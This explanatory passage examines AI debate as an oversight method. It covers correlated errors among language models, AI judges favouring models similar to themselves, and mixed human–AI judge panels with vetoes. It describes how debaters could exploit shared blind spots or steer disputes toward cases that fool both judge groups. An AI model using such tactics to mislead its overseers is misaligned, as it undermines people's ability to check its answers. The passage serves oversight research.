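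Checking whether a panel of models agrees with people is a sensible test for routine grading, but it can't reveal a weakness that the models and people share. If a misleading answer fools both the human graders and the panel, the panel's wrong verdict counts as correct.

Models from different developers are also less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

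Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But a panel judging a debate could face the same problem, because a debater defending a false answer would also try to make it tempting.

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of questions and both be wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, they must both be wrong on 7 per cent, which is seven times as many shared mistakes.

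In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) devised a measure that corrects for accuracy in this way. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies tested models that have since been overtaken, but the trend they found gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

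### Would human and AI judges make different mistakes?

A mixed panel helps most when the tricks that fool people don't fool the AI judges. Suppose the human judges and the AI judges are each misled in 20 per cent of debates, by different tricks and independently of each other. If a verdict requires both groups to agree, the panel reaches one in 68 per cent of debates, and 94 per cent of those verdicts are right. If each group is still misled in 20 per cent of debates, but the same trick fools both in 10 per cent, only 87.5 per cent of the verdicts are right.

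The two groups should each have a veto. In an ordinary majority vote, a debater could win by fooling whichever group had more members.

Some evidence suggests that humans and AI systems have different weaknesses. Human amateurs could see a trap that the Go program KataGo missed, and image alterations designed using ordinary neural networks had almost no effect on what people said they saw. An AI judge can also reread a long debate without getting tired and check 37 factual claims in the time a person needs to check one.

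Other evidence suggests that AI and human biases overlap. Language models learn from human writing and ratings, so they may pick up human biases. In the detective-story experiment, the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, and those tricks also swayed people. This shows that some tricks work on both, but without a comparison group of rejected tricks, it doesn't show that the AI judges' reactions predicted the human ones.

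Weak AI judges may be easier to fool than people. Judges as capable as the debaters might recognise a strategy that no person could, but people would have to trust them, and training trustworthy systems of that ability is the problem debate was meant to solve. Judges that came from the same model as the debaters might also share its blind spots.

When the groups disagree, researchers could study the debate more closely and look for whatever persuaded one group and not the other, even if nobody knows which group is right. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar check, comparing a learned judge with a person, but a judge trained to imitate people is a poor choice for catching human mistakes. An AI judge trained mainly on problems with provable answers might make mistakes that are more independent of people's, though its skill might not carry over to questions without proofs.

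In the example with independent errors, both groups are wrong in only 4 per cent of debates. But debaters could learn to steer disputes towards those cases, as they could exploit a single judge's rare mistakes. Researchers would need to measure again how often both groups are wrong after training debaters against the panel.
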